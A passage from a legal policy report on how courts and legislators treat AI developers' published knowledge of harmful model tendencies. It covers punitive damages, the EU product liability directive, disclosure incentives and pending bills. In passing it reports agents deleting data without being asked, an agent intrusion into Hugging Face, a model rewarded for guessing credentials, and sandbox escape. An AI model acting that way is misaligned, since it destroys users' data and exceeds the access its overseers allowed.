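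According to Hanson Bridgett (2025), the judge also admitted evidence of other Autopilot crashes, though she criticized the plaintiffs for quoting statements out of context. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash. As with the verdict against Meta, nobody knows which evidence mattered most to the jury.

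Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and its latest entries are briefs from July. The Chamber relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over Autopilot because the system was state of the art and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. If the Eleventh Circuit follows *Banner*, AI developers will have a strong argument that clear warnings protect them from punitive damages, at least in Florida.

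The parties also disagree about the ratio. The Chamber compares the $200 million with Tesla's own share of the compensation, a ratio of 4.7 to 1, which would exceed Florida's usual limit. Bloom compared it with the full $129 million, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. In the invented case, if a jury found the deployer half responsible for the deletion, a four-to-one award would be $800,000 on the Chamber's approach and $1.6 million on Bloom's.

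The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and points out that the jury mostly blamed the driver. The second point is weak because a company can consciously disregard a danger even if someone else contributes more to the accident.

### Two readings of a system card

A claimant can present a system card as proof that the developer knew about the danger and released the model anyway. VandeHei and Allen expect the developers' lawyers to answer that the companies were open about the dangers and worked hard to reduce them. The card can prove knowledge, but if it is the only evidence, the developer has the better argument, because publishing a problem so that customers can guard against it is nearly the opposite of disregarding it. In *Walters*, the court counted OpenAI's warnings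 and its work to reduce errors as evidence against malice, although defamation law defines malice differently than punitive damages law does.

Four kinds of evidence could change that, and plaintiffs suing OpenAI already allege versions of all of them.

An overruled internal objection is probably the most damaging evidence, because it can show that a particular leader heard the warning and rejected it. The objection has to have reached someone with authority, and it has to have been about the danger that later caused the harm. First County Bank's suit over Suzanne Adams's death alleges that OpenAI's safety team objected to shortened testing, but shortened testing alone is more consistent with carelessness than with malice.

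The defendant's refusal to make a cheap fix was central to *Grimshaw*. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, Adams's son, makes a similar allegation in its suit for punitive damages, according to Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*. The estate says OpenAI should have made ChatGPT automatically end conversations that put identified people at risk. It would still have to show that this was practical and that someone in charge knew why it was needed.

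Tesla's experience suggests that marketing can make an honest model card look worse. Florida's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and ran advertisements that didn't mention the chatbot's mistakes. The Florida Attorney General also alleges that Sam Altman personally chose which features went into production and approved the unlawful conduct. A claimant in California would need evidence of that kind to meet the state's rule about officers. The Florida Attorney General's office has also made arguments to the Eleventh Circuit in the Tesla appeal that overlap with a failed state bill to restrict punitive damages against makers of driving systems, according to Electrek.

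On the facts given so far, the invented developer would probably avoid punitive damages. It declined the safer recipe, but it published both deletion rates, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the recipe's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. But suppose the safety team had urged the chief executive to use the recipe, and the executive refused because a rival was about to release its own agent. Suppose the company also advertised that its agent "never deletes anything you need". A jury could reasonably find malice or fraud on those facts, and the system card would help prove that the company knew the advertisement was false.

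### Can insurance pay?

In California, the developer would have to pay a punitive award itself. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Home Insurance Co.* (1981), which Alexi excerpts, a California appeals court held that public policy forbids insurance coverage for punitive damages even when nobody has found that the policyholder intended harm, because a company that could pass the cost to an insurer would escape the punishment. Other states are more permissive. Delaware's supreme court allowed such coverage in 1986, so the result may depend on which state's law governs the policy.

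Compensatory damages are easier to insure than punitive damages, even when the developer knew of the tendency. In 1995, California's supreme court held that a risk remains insurable as long as some uncertainty remains about the loss or the policyholder's liability for it. A developer that expects 250 destructive actions a month still doesn't know who will sue or for how much. But its insurer may deny coverage based on the policy's wording, because standard general liability policies exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. These policies also usually don't count electronic data as property, so the developer may need separate technology coverage for deleted databases. The developer should disclose its model's deletion rates when applying for insurance, because California lets an insurer rescind a policy if the applicant concealed an important fact.

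## How do the European Union's new product liability rules treat a documented tendency?

A developer's knowledge matters much less under the European Union's new product liability law than under American negligence law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. A system card is therefore useful mainly as evidence of how safe the product is. But the directive compensates only people, not companies, and excludes data used for professional purposes, so the deployer in the invented case can't use it to recover the $400,000.

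The new directive replaces one from 1985, and member states must write its requirements into their own laws by December 9, 2026. It applies to products that first reach the EU market, or that a business first uses there, on or after that date. Every OpenAI and Anthropic model discussed so far came out earlier, so the old rules would normally still govern it. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under those rules. It is unclear whether the new rules would protect someone who first subscribes to such a model in 2027. An update could also bring an older model under the new rules, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one. The update would have to change the model in a way that the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also alter or increase the danger.

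### Which companies count as manufacturers?

As adopted, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product, which settles for the EU the question that *Garcia* left open in the United States. According to its recitals, the explanatory opening paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles, software is a product whether customers download it or use it over the internet, and providers of AI systems are manufacturers.

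Information, by contrast, isn't a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the European Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't defective merely because it had printed dangerous advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours. A chatbot's maker could argue that harmful answers are information too. That argument is much weaker for a coding agent, because the recitals mention that software can cause damage "through its execution", and an agent deletes a database by executing a command.

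A developer that sells a finished coding agent is its manufacturer. A developer that sells only access to a model may be the manufacturer of a component. A component manufacturer is liable if its component was defective and made the finished product defective, unless it proves that the component's defect resulted from the finished product's design or from instructions given by the finished product's manufacturer.

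A business that builds a model into its own app, or puts its brand on someone else's agent, is also a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this rule with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, but notes that the directive doesn't cover lost money. When both companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either. The deployer in the invented case only runs the agent for its own purposes, so it isn't a manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the agent.

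If the developer is outside the EU, as OpenAI and Anthropic are, the victim can also sue the importer or the developer's authorized representative in the EU. Free and open-source software is exempt only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services might not qualify.

### How does a system card bear on whether an agent is defective?

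Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including nine that the article lists.

| Circumstance | How a system card bears on it |
|---|---|
| Presentation and characteristics, including labels and instructions | The deletion rates describe the agent. The card may also form part of the agent's presentation if customers see it. |
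| Reasonably foreseeable use | Tests on cleanup jobs show that the developer foresaw such jobs. |
| Ability to keep learning after release | This matters for an agent that remembers earlier sessions. A tendency from training already exists at release, so it belongs in the first row. |
| Foreseeable effects of other products | A card that covers only single agents says little about the safety of teams of agents. |
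| When the product reached the market or left the manufacturer's control | For a hosted agent, later test results count too. |
| Safety and cybersecurity requirements | Results on prompt injection may show that the agent falls short. |
| Recalls and other safety interventions | A later card may report that the developer withdrew a model. A court may consider this, but it doesn't create a presumption of a defect. |
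| Needs of the intended users | Rates from tests with professional programmers may not suit an agent for the general public. |
| Failure of a product meant to prevent damage | This seldom applies to a coding agent, but it would apply to a separate tool for blocking deletions. |

The directive leaves a developer little room to argue that publishing its agent's deletion rates lowered the safety that people could expect. The standard is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, and few members of the public have read a system card. Under the recitals, a manufacturer also can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product".

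A prominent notice on the screen is more likely to lower expectations, because it affects how the developer presents the agent. Even then, the developer has to allow for foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration such as approving the two-hundredth permission prompt without reading it.

The card is more useful to the claimant. If people are entitled to expect that an agent won't delete their files without being asked, the card proves that this agent sometimes does. The developer would reply that no software is perfect and that 1 session in 20,000 is an acceptable rate. The directive sets no acceptable rate, so the courts will have to decide.

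Unlike the Restatement (Third), the directive doesn't require the claimant to prove that a safer design was available. A claimant could cite the safer training recipe or a competitor's safer agent, but only as one circumstance among others, because a better product on the market doesn't by itself prove a defect. The developer can't defend itself by replying that nobody specified the deletions, because according to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

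### What do the evidence rules add to a published card?

Courts in many European countries give claimants much less access to an opponent's files than American courts do. Article 9 narrows that gap by requiring the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate, once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. A published deletion rate and a log of the deletion should be enough.

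The developer may even have to compile data it already holds into new documents, such as a table of deletion rates for each kind of job, but the order wouldn't oblige it to run new tests. A claimant could also ask for any existing comparison of the released agent with the safer recipe. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that many member states don't treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged, so a claimant in those states might obtain a memo that an American court would protect.

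The German government's bill to implement the directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), estimates that a disclosure order takes a company about 40 minutes of work. That average covers all kinds of products and is hardly realistic for a developer with millions of transcripts. BDI, the federation of German industry, objects that there could be abusive lawsuits and wants stronger protection for trade secrets, according to an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister des Bundestags, 2026). The directive does let courts restrict who sees such material.

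Article 10 still requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but it provides several presumptions that can help. A court presumes that the product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The EU's Code of Practice for AI models is voluntary, so a breach of the Code alone would not trigger this presumption.

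The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, much as Ramakrishnan proposes for American law. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. Deleting a folder after the user told the agent not to seems nearly as clear a malfunction, but some overeager deletions would be harder to classify.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. A card that reports unrequested deletions is good evidence that data loss is typical of the defect. The presumption could help a claimant who would lose in the United States because the safer recipe prevents only 40% of deletions. The claimant probably doesn't have to show that the recipe would have prevented this particular deletion, because under the directive the defect is the agent's lack of safety, not the developer's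 failure to use the recipe.

A further presumption helps claimants when technical complexity makes their case excessively difficult to prove. They need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, without explaining how the AI system works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that another program deleted the files.

### Updates and contract terms

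A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the product probably became defective after its release. It can't use that defense if the defect comes from software, or a lack of safety updates, within its control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer is able to supply updates, so a developer that hosts its agent keeps control while it does so.

GPT-5.6 overstepped more often than GPT-5.5. A developer that switched existing customers to a model with that kind of increase couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent was safe when they subscribed. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates, but a developer that leaves a dangerous tendency in place may have to pay for the resulting harm. If a customer has downloaded the model and negligently fails to install a safer version, a court can reduce or refuse that customer's compensation.

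Article 15 of the directive forbids contract terms that limit or exclude liability to the injured person. The liability caps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms therefore can't limit a claim under the directive. The developer also can't reduce what it owes a victim by blaming the deployer. But Article 15 protects only injured people, so the developer may still ask the deployer to reimburse it under an indemnity.

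### Who can claim, and for what?

The directive covers only damage suffered by people, not companies. This damage can be death, personal injury, damage to property other than the product itself, or the destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognized harm to mental health, so the directive fits the injuries in the chatbot cases better than most losses from coding agents. It excludes purely financial losses, so Sebastian Heyneman's $31,000 sponsorship would fall outside it.

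Owners can claim for damaged property unless they use it exclusively for work, but they can't claim for lost or corrupted data that they use even partly for work. If an agent ruined a laptop that a freelancer used for both work and games, the freelancer could claim for the laptop but not for the client files on it. The European Parliament and Council excluded data used for work to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

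In the invented case, the deployer is a company and its database is professional data. Either fact alone rules out its claim, and the same is true of its corporate customers. But suppose that $60,000 of the customers' $300,000 loss is the cost of restoring family photos for 600 private people, at $100 each. The developer could owe these people that $60,000, or about 9% of the $700,000 total loss. It would owe them nothing for photos they could restore for free from a backup.

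Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that the new rules drop a €500 deductible for property damage, which would have eliminated a $100 claim if it had applied to data. Few people would sue over that amount, but the directive allows someone else to sue on behalf of a group.

The developer may object that the photos were professional data because the deployer stored them as part of its business. The directive doesn't specify whose use counts. For property used both privately and professionally, the German federal government looks at how the injured person used it. Applying the same approach to data would favor the private customers and fit the directive's aim of protecting people. The customers' argument is much weaker for an online shop's record of a customer's purchases, which the customer may never have used.

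The deployer would have to sue for breach of contract or under national fault-based law, which the directive leaves in place. In a fault-based claim, the developer's knowledge matters again, and so does the system card as proof of it. A member state might also extend strict liability to business losses. In 2009, the European Court of Justice allowed France to do this for damage to business property because the old directive didn't cover such damage, but nobody has tested that reasoning on business data under the new directive.

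### Which countries have adopted the rules?

Reed Smith found in late summer 2026 that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Nicolas reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) that Germany's parliament passed its law in October and that the law takes effect on December 9. According to Januschewsky, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

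Delay matters because a directive doesn't directly bind private companies. Courts in a country that misses the deadline must interpret existing law to match the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. A private customer in Austria might therefore lose a claim that a German customer would win, and have to seek compensation from the Austrian state instead.

The national laws may also differ in substance. The Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make a presumption easier to obtain. Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

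### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The deployer might have gained more from the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed separately in 2022. It covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* describes powers for courts to request evidence from AI providers and a presumption of causation under certain conditions. But courts could have ordered evidence only about high-risk AI systems, and many coding agents would probably not have counted as high-risk.

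In February 2025, the Commission announced plans to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The Commission formally withdrew it that October in *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the Act regulates developers without giving their victims a right to compensation.

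Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. The Hugging Face intrusion illustrates the gap such a law would fill. The new product liability directive would do little for Hugging Face, because the directive compensates individuals, not companies, and because OpenAI had not put the agents it was testing on the market.

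## Does liability for documented tendencies discourage testing and disclosure?

Liability probably discourages some testing, and it gives a developer's staff a reason not to write things down. The incentive to hide a tendency the developer has already found is much weaker, because concealment can lead to fraud claims and punitive damages. These conclusions rest mostly on reasoning, not measurement. The nearest evidence, from carmakers, social media companies and hospitals, is mixed.

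VandeHei and Allen call candor "good for safety but terrible for litigation" and expect companies' chief lawyers to push for less of it. The litigation risk is real. LASST sued OpenAI 34 days after the company published its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, and relied heavily on that report.

### The foreseeability paradox

In *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026), Rane develops the worry into a legal argument. Negligence law generally holds people responsible only for harm they could foresee. People can often predict one another's behavior because they share bodies, experiences and culture, but the intuitions this gives them are misleading when applied to AI. Rane gives the example of an image classifier that seemed to recognize wolves but had learned to recognize snow, because the wolves in its training photos were usually standing in snow.

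An ordinary user can't foresee much of what an AI system will do. Its developer is best placed to learn more by studying it but has the least incentive to do so, because each study makes more harms foreseeable and so adds to the damages the developer may have to pay.

Rane would keep foreseeability but base responsibility on how well each party acted on its knowledge of the system's tendencies. The proposal includes legal presumptions that AI behavior is unusually unpredictable, which developers could rebut by publishing full analyses of a model's behavior, with data others can check, and by having independent testers try the model on a representative range of real uses.

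### When does it pay to look?

Constructive knowledge also counts, so a developer that never tests for deletions may still be liable. This only partly answers Rane, because the claimant then has to prove what the missing test would have found, which is harder than reading a rate from a system card. Not testing therefore still gives the developer some legal advantage.

Testing also has value to a developer, because it can't fix a tendency it hasn't found. In the invented case, suppose serious deletions cost $2 million a month, leaving aside the caps in the developer's contracts. Suppose also that claimants recover 60% of their losses from a developer that published the tendency, but only 30% from one that never tested for it. The developer that never tested pays $600,000 a month. One that published the tendency and used the safer recipe, which prevents 75% of the deletions, pays 60% of the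 remaining $500,000, or $300,000. If it published the tendency but changed nothing, it would pay $1.2 million.

More generally, looking reduces liability if

1 − *r* < *q* / *p*,

where *r* is the share of the harm that the fix prevents, *p* is the share of losses that claimants recover from a developer that looked, and *q* is the share they recover from one that didn't. With these figures, the fix has to prevent more than half of the harm. A recipe that prevented only 40% would leave the developer paying $720,000, so it would have done better not to look. The cost of the test and the fix raises the bar further. The paradox is therefore most serious for tendencies that are easy to find but hard to fix.

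A developer that has tested its model must still decide whether to publish the results. A claimant can usually obtain them in discovery, so keeping them out of the system card offers little protection in court, though it may prevent some lawsuits from starting. A developer that stays silent also gives up several defenses. The court in *Walters* counted OpenAI's warnings in its favor, and a deployer that ignored a prominent warning may share the blame. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) notes that in four states and the District of Columbia, a claimant who is even 1% at fault for its own harm can recover nothing. Another 33 states bar recovery once the claimant's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%. These rules mainly concern negligence, but they give a developer a strong reason to warn deployers clearly.

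Another reply to Rane is that the law already requires some publication. But California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on catastrophic risks, so they do little to require publication about ordinary deletions.

### What happened in other industries

General Motors' handling of a faulty ignition switch suggests that litigation can affect safety records. In 2014, the company recalled millions of cars because the switch could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom GM hired to investigate, reported that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. In training material from 2008, GM also advised employees to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". GM took more than a decade to order the recall. Poor records weren't the only reason, but they probably made it harder for engineers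 to connect the crashes.

Social media offers a similar example. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a Senate committee that the company's lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. They said this began after a 2021 leak of Meta's research on teenagers. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies since the start of 2022. The leak also led to hearings and bad publicity, so it is unclear how much of any change in Meta's research practices came from fear of lawsuits.

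A month later, a judge in the District of Columbia ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect some communications in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to limit or remove findings about harm to teenagers. If a developer asks its lawyers to soften a system card, those communications could be more damaging evidence than the card itself.

Medicine provides the best evidence on the other side. In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period. Michigan's program also combined disclosure with compensation, while publishing a system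 card involves only disclosure.

Gallagher and colleagues (2006) surveyed 2,637 doctors in the United States and Canada. Malpractice suits are less common in Canada, but attitudes toward disclosing errors were similar in both countries, and doctors who thought a lawsuit more likely were no less supportive of disclosure. The researchers suggested that medical culture might be a bigger barrier than liability. But these were survey answers from doctors, and a company with a legal department may behave differently.

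### Have system cards become less candid?

Recent system cards show no steady decline in disclosure. Anthropic gave exact failure rates for destructive actions in April 2026 but used only the word "sometimes" in June, which looks like the vagueness VandeHei and Allen predict. In September, however, it disclosed that it had mistakenly rewarded a model for guessing credentials, and its card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, has separate sections on narrower tendencies such as escaping the sandbox. OpenAI has likewise published precise test scores for some agents and only general comparisons for others.

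Even a clear decline in detail would be hard to attribute to liability. A developer may drop a test because nearly every new model passes it, or withhold details to stop attackers from using them. Anthropic published the Mythos 5.2 card after most of the lawsuits described earlier, so those suits had not stopped it from reporting on unwanted behavior. But one developer's card is weak evidence about the industry, and it doesn't show which tests the company decided not to run.

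### Keeping safety tests out of court

One remedy is an evidence privilege, which would stop claimants from using a developer's safety tests against it. In the calculation above, it would lower *p*, the share recovered from a developer that tested. Some federal courts have recognized a privilege for a company's critical self-analysis, but most have been reluctant to do so, so the privilege would probably require a statute.

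Federal law keeps information gathered for certain road safety programs out of damages cases. Congress passed it because states worried that listing their dangerous intersections would help accident victims sue them. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003) but interpreted it narrowly. Plaintiffs could still get accident reports from a sheriff who had collected them for law enforcement, even if the county had also used them to apply for safety funding.

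A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's test results but not the agent's logs. The hypothetical deployer could still prove the deletion and pay an expert to test the agent, but it couldn't cite the developer's rate of 1 in 20,000. The rule would also protect a developer that found the tendency and did nothing, so a sensible version would not apply if the developer failed to warn its customers.

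A privilege may protect developers less than they hope. Most states keep some apologies by doctors out of evidence, but McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) found that these laws did not reduce malpractice risk. The laws increased the chance of being sued for doctors who don't regularly perform surgery. An apology may alert a patient to a mistake, and excluding it from evidence doesn't stop the patient from finding other proof. A published deletion rate could alert deployers in the same way.

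Aviation shows that narrower protection can be enough to encourage reporting. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA program can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration. The program does not give airlines immunity from passengers' lawsuits, but it has still received more than 2 million reports.

### Immunity in return for disclosure

The RISE Act's immunity for products that professionals use would go further than a privilege, but it would encourage disclosure much more than testing. According to Haykel, a developer would lose the immunity by acting recklessly or fraudulently, or by failing to meet its disclosure duties. Those duties cover only known failure modes, so a developer that never tested for deletions could publish a truthful model card that doesn't mention them and still qualify, unless a court found its ignorance reckless.

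California's SB 813, as amended in May 2025, tried to address that weakness through outside audits. Private organizations chartered by the state's attorney general would certify developers, which could use the certificate as a defense to claims for personal injury or property damage. Haykel warns that certifiers competing for developers' business might lower their standards. An audit could also become outdated within weeks or months. Because the scheme was voluntary, the least careful developers could stay out.

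OpenAI backed SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to have published safety and transparency reports and not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The bill would not affect the developer of the invented agent, because the harm from its deletions falls far below these thresholds. In a disaster large enough for the bill to cover, a developer that had published a general safety report might qualify for protection without ever having tested for the tendency that caused the harm.

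Immunity also weakens the incentive to fix a problem. If a developer owes nothing once it has disclosed a tendency, adopting a safer training method can't reduce its liability. Zabinski and Black (2022) studied five states that capped some malpractice damages and found that patient safety gradually declined afterward. Immunity removes much more liability than a cap, so it could harm safety more, though hospitals and AI developers differ in many ways.

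### Making disclosure compulsory

Compulsory disclosure would keep developers who report their findings from being at a disadvantage to those who stay silent. But developers could still avoid having anything to report by not testing, so the rule would also have to require specific tests, including how many sessions to run and under what conditions.

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, comes closer to this. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), developers would have to submit information to the Department of Energy, which would run a program to test advanced AI. Blumenthal was still urging support for the bill at a hearing on September 30, 2026. The bill focuses on dangers such as loss of control and weaponization, so a developer could comply without telling customers anything new, whether it had published its model's deletion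 rate or never measured it.

The Trump administration has demanded disclosure without new legislation. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the administration's new AI task force told companies on October 9 to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm. The task force did not specify the penalty for noncompliance. The demand covers incidents, which people outside the company will often notice anyway, but not safety test results.

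### Liability that does not depend on knowledge

Strict liability removes much of the advantage of not testing. If claimants in the invented case recovered 60% of their losses whether or not the developer had tested, a developer that never tested would pay $1.2 million a month, the same as one that tested and changed nothing. Any fix would then reduce the developer's liability. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged Congress at the September hearing to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Strict liability encourages testing more than it encourages publication, because a developer could find and fix a tendency without telling anyone.

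The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people harmed by AI systems sue "just as they can with any other product", as a supporter puts it in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. That would settle the product question that *Garcia* left open. A claimant could then allege a design defect without proving what the developer knew, though the published rates would still help prove the defect.

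The most detailed proposal is the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for states that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. It would classify the most advanced AI models as products, including those used over the internet, and treat their developers as manufacturers. A harmful output would be attributed to the product even if nobody had foreseen it. Courts would still use existing tests for defects, so a developer would not have to pay for every accident.

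The model bill also addresses developers that don't test their models. In deciding whether a model was defective, courts would consider whether the developer had tested it adequately, including under realistic conditions, and whether it had documented known limitations in a form deployers could use. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer couldn't produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have hurt its case. Such a rule would have given GM's employees much less reason to avoid taking notes.

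A developer that published its tests would get some credit for testing and documentation, but it would also have to record any decision to release a model despite a known risk. The hypothetical developer's record would show that it declined the safer recipe. The bill would also void contract clauses that limit claims or make deployers cover the developer's liability. If the developer had fallen short on testing, controls or security, a court could find its model defective even if the model met the state of the art. A candid developer might find these rules harsh, but it would still be better off than a rival with no records.

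### The Senate's agent bill

The best-known recent proposal in Congress is a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley explained the principle at a Senate hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

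Before the bill was introduced, Roll Call described Hawley's plan as liability for "reckless design". The bill's terms seem narrower than that. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the bill as an amendment to the federal computer-hacking statute. A developer would be liable if it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack.

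The difference between those standards matters because recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a risk, so a developer that never tested its agent could argue that it had nothing to ignore. A "should have known" standard would cover that developer too. Because the required knowledge concerns the *ability* to hack, which leading developers routinely test for, they could hardly deny knowing. A case against them would then depend mostly on their safeguards. The invented agent's deletion might not be covered at all, because the deployer had given the agent access to the database.

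A House draft called the CLAIM Act would help bystanders more directly. The draft, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

The following table compares how the main proposals would treat two developers whose agents have the same tendency.

| Proposal | Developer that published the tendency | Developer that never looked |
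|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Immune from covered claims unless reckless or fraudulent | May qualify too, because it had no known failure to disclose |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Protected in very large disasters if it also published the required reports and was not reckless | Same, if its reports were otherwise complete |
| AI LEAD Act | Liable if the product was defective; its figures help prove this | Liable if the product was defective, but the claimant has to produce the figures |
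| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Liable if defective, with some credit for testing and documentation | Liable if defective; the lack of tests and records counts against it |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (hacking only) | Liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards | Also liable without such safeguards if it should have known that the agent could hack |

Federal bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, though their sponsors can introduce them again.

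### Could Congress override state liability law?

Most of the legal claims discussed in this report arise under state law, which Congress could override. In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

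Ordinary negligence and product liability law might survive federal preemption because it doesn't target AI. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state boat safety "laws or regulations" did not block an injury claim based on judge-made law, partly because the statute expressly preserved such claims. In other cases, including *Durnell*, the Court has treated a jury verdict as a forbidden state requirement. State statutes written specifically for AI would be easier to challenge, including California's ban on defendants blaming the AI and any law based on the Future of Life Institute's model legislation.

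Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a broader draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Its effect on disclosure would depend on who could enforce the duty. If only the government could, and the override also covered ordinary tort claims, neither developer in the table would have to fear a lawsuit from the deployer. The developer that published its deletion rate would have less reason to withhold such information, but both developers would have less reason to fix the problem.
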